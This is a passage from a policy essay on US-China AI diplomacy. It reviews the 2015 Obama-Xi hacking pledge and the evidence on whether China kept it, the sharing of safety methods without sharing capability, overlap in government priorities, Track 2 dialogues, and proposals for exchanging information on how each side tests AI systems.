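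These cases suggest that civilians should run the AI line, as Elmgren and Koh recommend, and that duty officers should be able to exchange technical facts without waiting for a political decision. An officer can send a message such as "block these addresses" without judging who is to blame. Beijing may not give its duty officers even that much freedom.

### Did the 2015 hacking promise work?

The closest precedent for an unverified AI promise is the promise about hacking that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. Each government said it would not "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes. The two governments also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for disputes over requests for help.

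In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn*, a study of 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. FireEye had recorded 262 break-ins by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them on American networks. About 60 break-ins were active in February 2013, and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

The timing does not fit a simple story in which the promise caused the fall. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Reuters reported that the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, as the presidents' meeting approached. There are several rival explanations:

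- American pressure. The Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and in August 2015 the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions. On this view the threat did the work, and the promise recorded its success.
- Chinese reform. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which included soldiers who hacked for private clients. Much of the work later moved to the Ministry of State Security.
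- Better concealment. More skillful hackers would leave fewer traces for FireEye to count. FireEye itself described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused, and still successful.

FireEye's data cannot establish whether Beijing kept its promise. The company saw only the networks it had access to, and its monthly count combined trade-secret theft with the ordinary spying that the promise allowed. A fall in commercial theft but not in other spying would have been much better evidence that Beijing was complying.

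There were doubts from the beginning. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement. CrowdStrike blocked the attempts, so nobody could say what the hackers would have taken or for whom.

American officials later concluded that China had broken the promise. The US trade representative reported in 2018 that Chinese commercial hacking had continued. In November of that year Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with stealing data from more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies, allegedly in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the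 theft violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the cyber dialogue had lapsed after one meeting under Trump.

The promise probably reinforced a decline that had other causes, and it may have led to about two years of restraint. That restraint depended on conditions that many AI promises would lack. Hacked companies had the evidence on their own computers, so Washington could detect violations without Chinese permission, and it had sanctions ready. Evidence of a secret training run, however, would be in the violator's data center. The closest AI equivalent would be a promise about actions that reach into the other country, such as not letting autonomous agents attack its power grid.

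The wording of the promise also made it hard to police, because it banned theft meant to help companies, and a victim can see what hackers took but not why. A promise about AI agents would be easier to police if it covered what the agents did, whatever the purpose.

### Sharing safety methods without sharing capability

RAND's 2025 paper on engaging China over AI security cites the coded locks, known as permissive action links, that President John F. Kennedy ordered in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks were meant to prevent a thief or a rogue officer from setting the weapons off. American officials then let the Soviet Union learn about the idea, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would also have endangered the United States.

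The locks did not increase a bomb's power or range. Washington did not need to verify that Moscow installed them, because it would benefit from any that were installed and be no worse off if Moscow installed none. It could explain the principle without sharing circuit diagrams, which might have shown how to defeat the American locks.

Even sharing weapon locks could carry risks, because a military that trusts its safeguards may keep more weapons ready to fire or send them to more places. Safer AI could likewise encourage armed forces to use it more widely.

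AI also has fewer measures that improve only safety. Developers adopted training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it also made them much better products. A rival that learned such a method would get a system that was more capable as well as safer.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, reviews why rival states have worked together on strategic technologies before and uses existing US-China AI research collaborations as a case study. It then assesses areas of safety research by the risk that joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to do together.

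The paper is an analysis, not an experiment, so it shows where leaks are likely but not how often they happen. The table applies a similar test to several topics the two governments might discuss. The table's answers are inferences from the nature of each topic, not the paper's findings.

| Topic | Could it strengthen a rival's AI? | What might leak? |
|---|---|---|
| A common form for reporting incidents | No | Very little |
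| Devices for verifying a future agreement | Hardly | Weaknesses in chips and data centers |
| Protecting model weights from thieves | Indirectly, by making the rival's models harder to steal | How a company's defenses work |
| Making models follow instructions | Yes | Training methods |
| Tests of hacking or bioweapon skills | Yes, if the rival trains on the tests | Which attacks work |

Bessent has put pre-release testing on the agenda, but RAND has warned that a hacking test can also serve as training material. The two sides could keep the test questions secret and still describe how they choose test subjects, how many attempts they give a model and what result would stop a release.

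### Which topics do both governments care about?

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (McGlynn, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese government and company documents, in their original languages, to find common topics. The study used an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI rules, to code which risks each document raised and which kinds of governance it favored. It found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concerns about algorithmic transparency and system reliability, and support for involving many groups in governance.

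This helps officials draw up an agenda, since they can discuss reliability without first arguing about democracy. It is weaker evidence that the two countries agree, because two documents can both call for transparency even if one is about informing customers and the other is about informing the state. The documents also show only what governments and companies wanted to publish, and American policy changed a good deal in 2025.

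Unofficial talks are one way for the two countries to find out whether they mean the same thing by the same word. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, meeting in neutral countries and funded by two private foundations, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Its best-known product, the glossary of AI terms, addresses this problem. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit Track 2 talks with helping to prepare the official Geneva meeting of 2024.

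Members of the dialogue have also published proposals. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, suggests that the two countries share information about people who try to misuse models, including sample prompts and patterns of behavior. He also wants an AI hotline, partly because a criminal group could make an attack on one country look as if it came from the other. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, broadly agrees but wants any measures to leave room for economic development. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings doubts that such steps will be enough unless the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other.

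In September 2026 two more participants made proposals about military systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The last option matters because the caller will often not yet know what happened. Baptista and Chen reported that neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas. About a week later, however, the presidents agreed on an incident channel.

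Other unofficial meetings have included people who build AI models. The Financial Times later reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and endorsed red lines for AI, including one that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. These meetings show that experts from both countries can agree on a text. They aren't binding, and their influence on officials is hard to judge because the officials might have reached the same view anyway.

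### Is modest exchange worth having?

In a July 2026 Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed using the official dialogue to share information rather than to negotiate. Specialists from government agencies would meet often and explain how they test for a short list of dangers: help with cyberattacks; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. They would also compare ways of reducing those dangers. Neither side would do anything in return for the other's actions. Export controls, restrictions on open-weight models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

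MacCarthy and Schonander interpret the 2024 Lima statement the same way. They think that both presidents already wanted humans to control nuclear decisions, and that officials negotiated only when and where to say so.

They also want each delegation to have both political authority and technical knowledge. They write that the Americans sent technology specialists to Geneva while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the conversation drifted toward politics and trade. But the Chinese delegation included people from the science and industry ministries, so the mismatch may have been smaller than they suggest.

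Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, would aim for safety agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the speed of frontier development. Behind both positions is the objection that talks that set no limits on AI development can reassure the public while developers carry on as before.

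*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, supports talks and crisis channels because they set no limits. It warns against letting them drift toward enforceable limits, noting that the naval treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks.

The objection is correct that technical exchange would not slow anyone down. But the two countries can't agree on a limit instead while neither can check that the other is complying, and refusing to compare testing methods would not make verification possible any sooner. The danger is that an administration could cite a friendly meeting about testing as a reason not to require tests at home, in which case the exchange would have made AI less safe.

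One sign that the exchange was working would be a change in what developers do. Americans could look for this in Chinese models without inspectors, because many have open weights. A laboratory in California could download each new release and test whether it refused more requests for help with a pathogen than the last one did, though users can remove such safeguards. Chinese experts could test the American models available to them, but not the most capable ones. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander consider the subject of such access too sensitive in Washington to put on the agenda.
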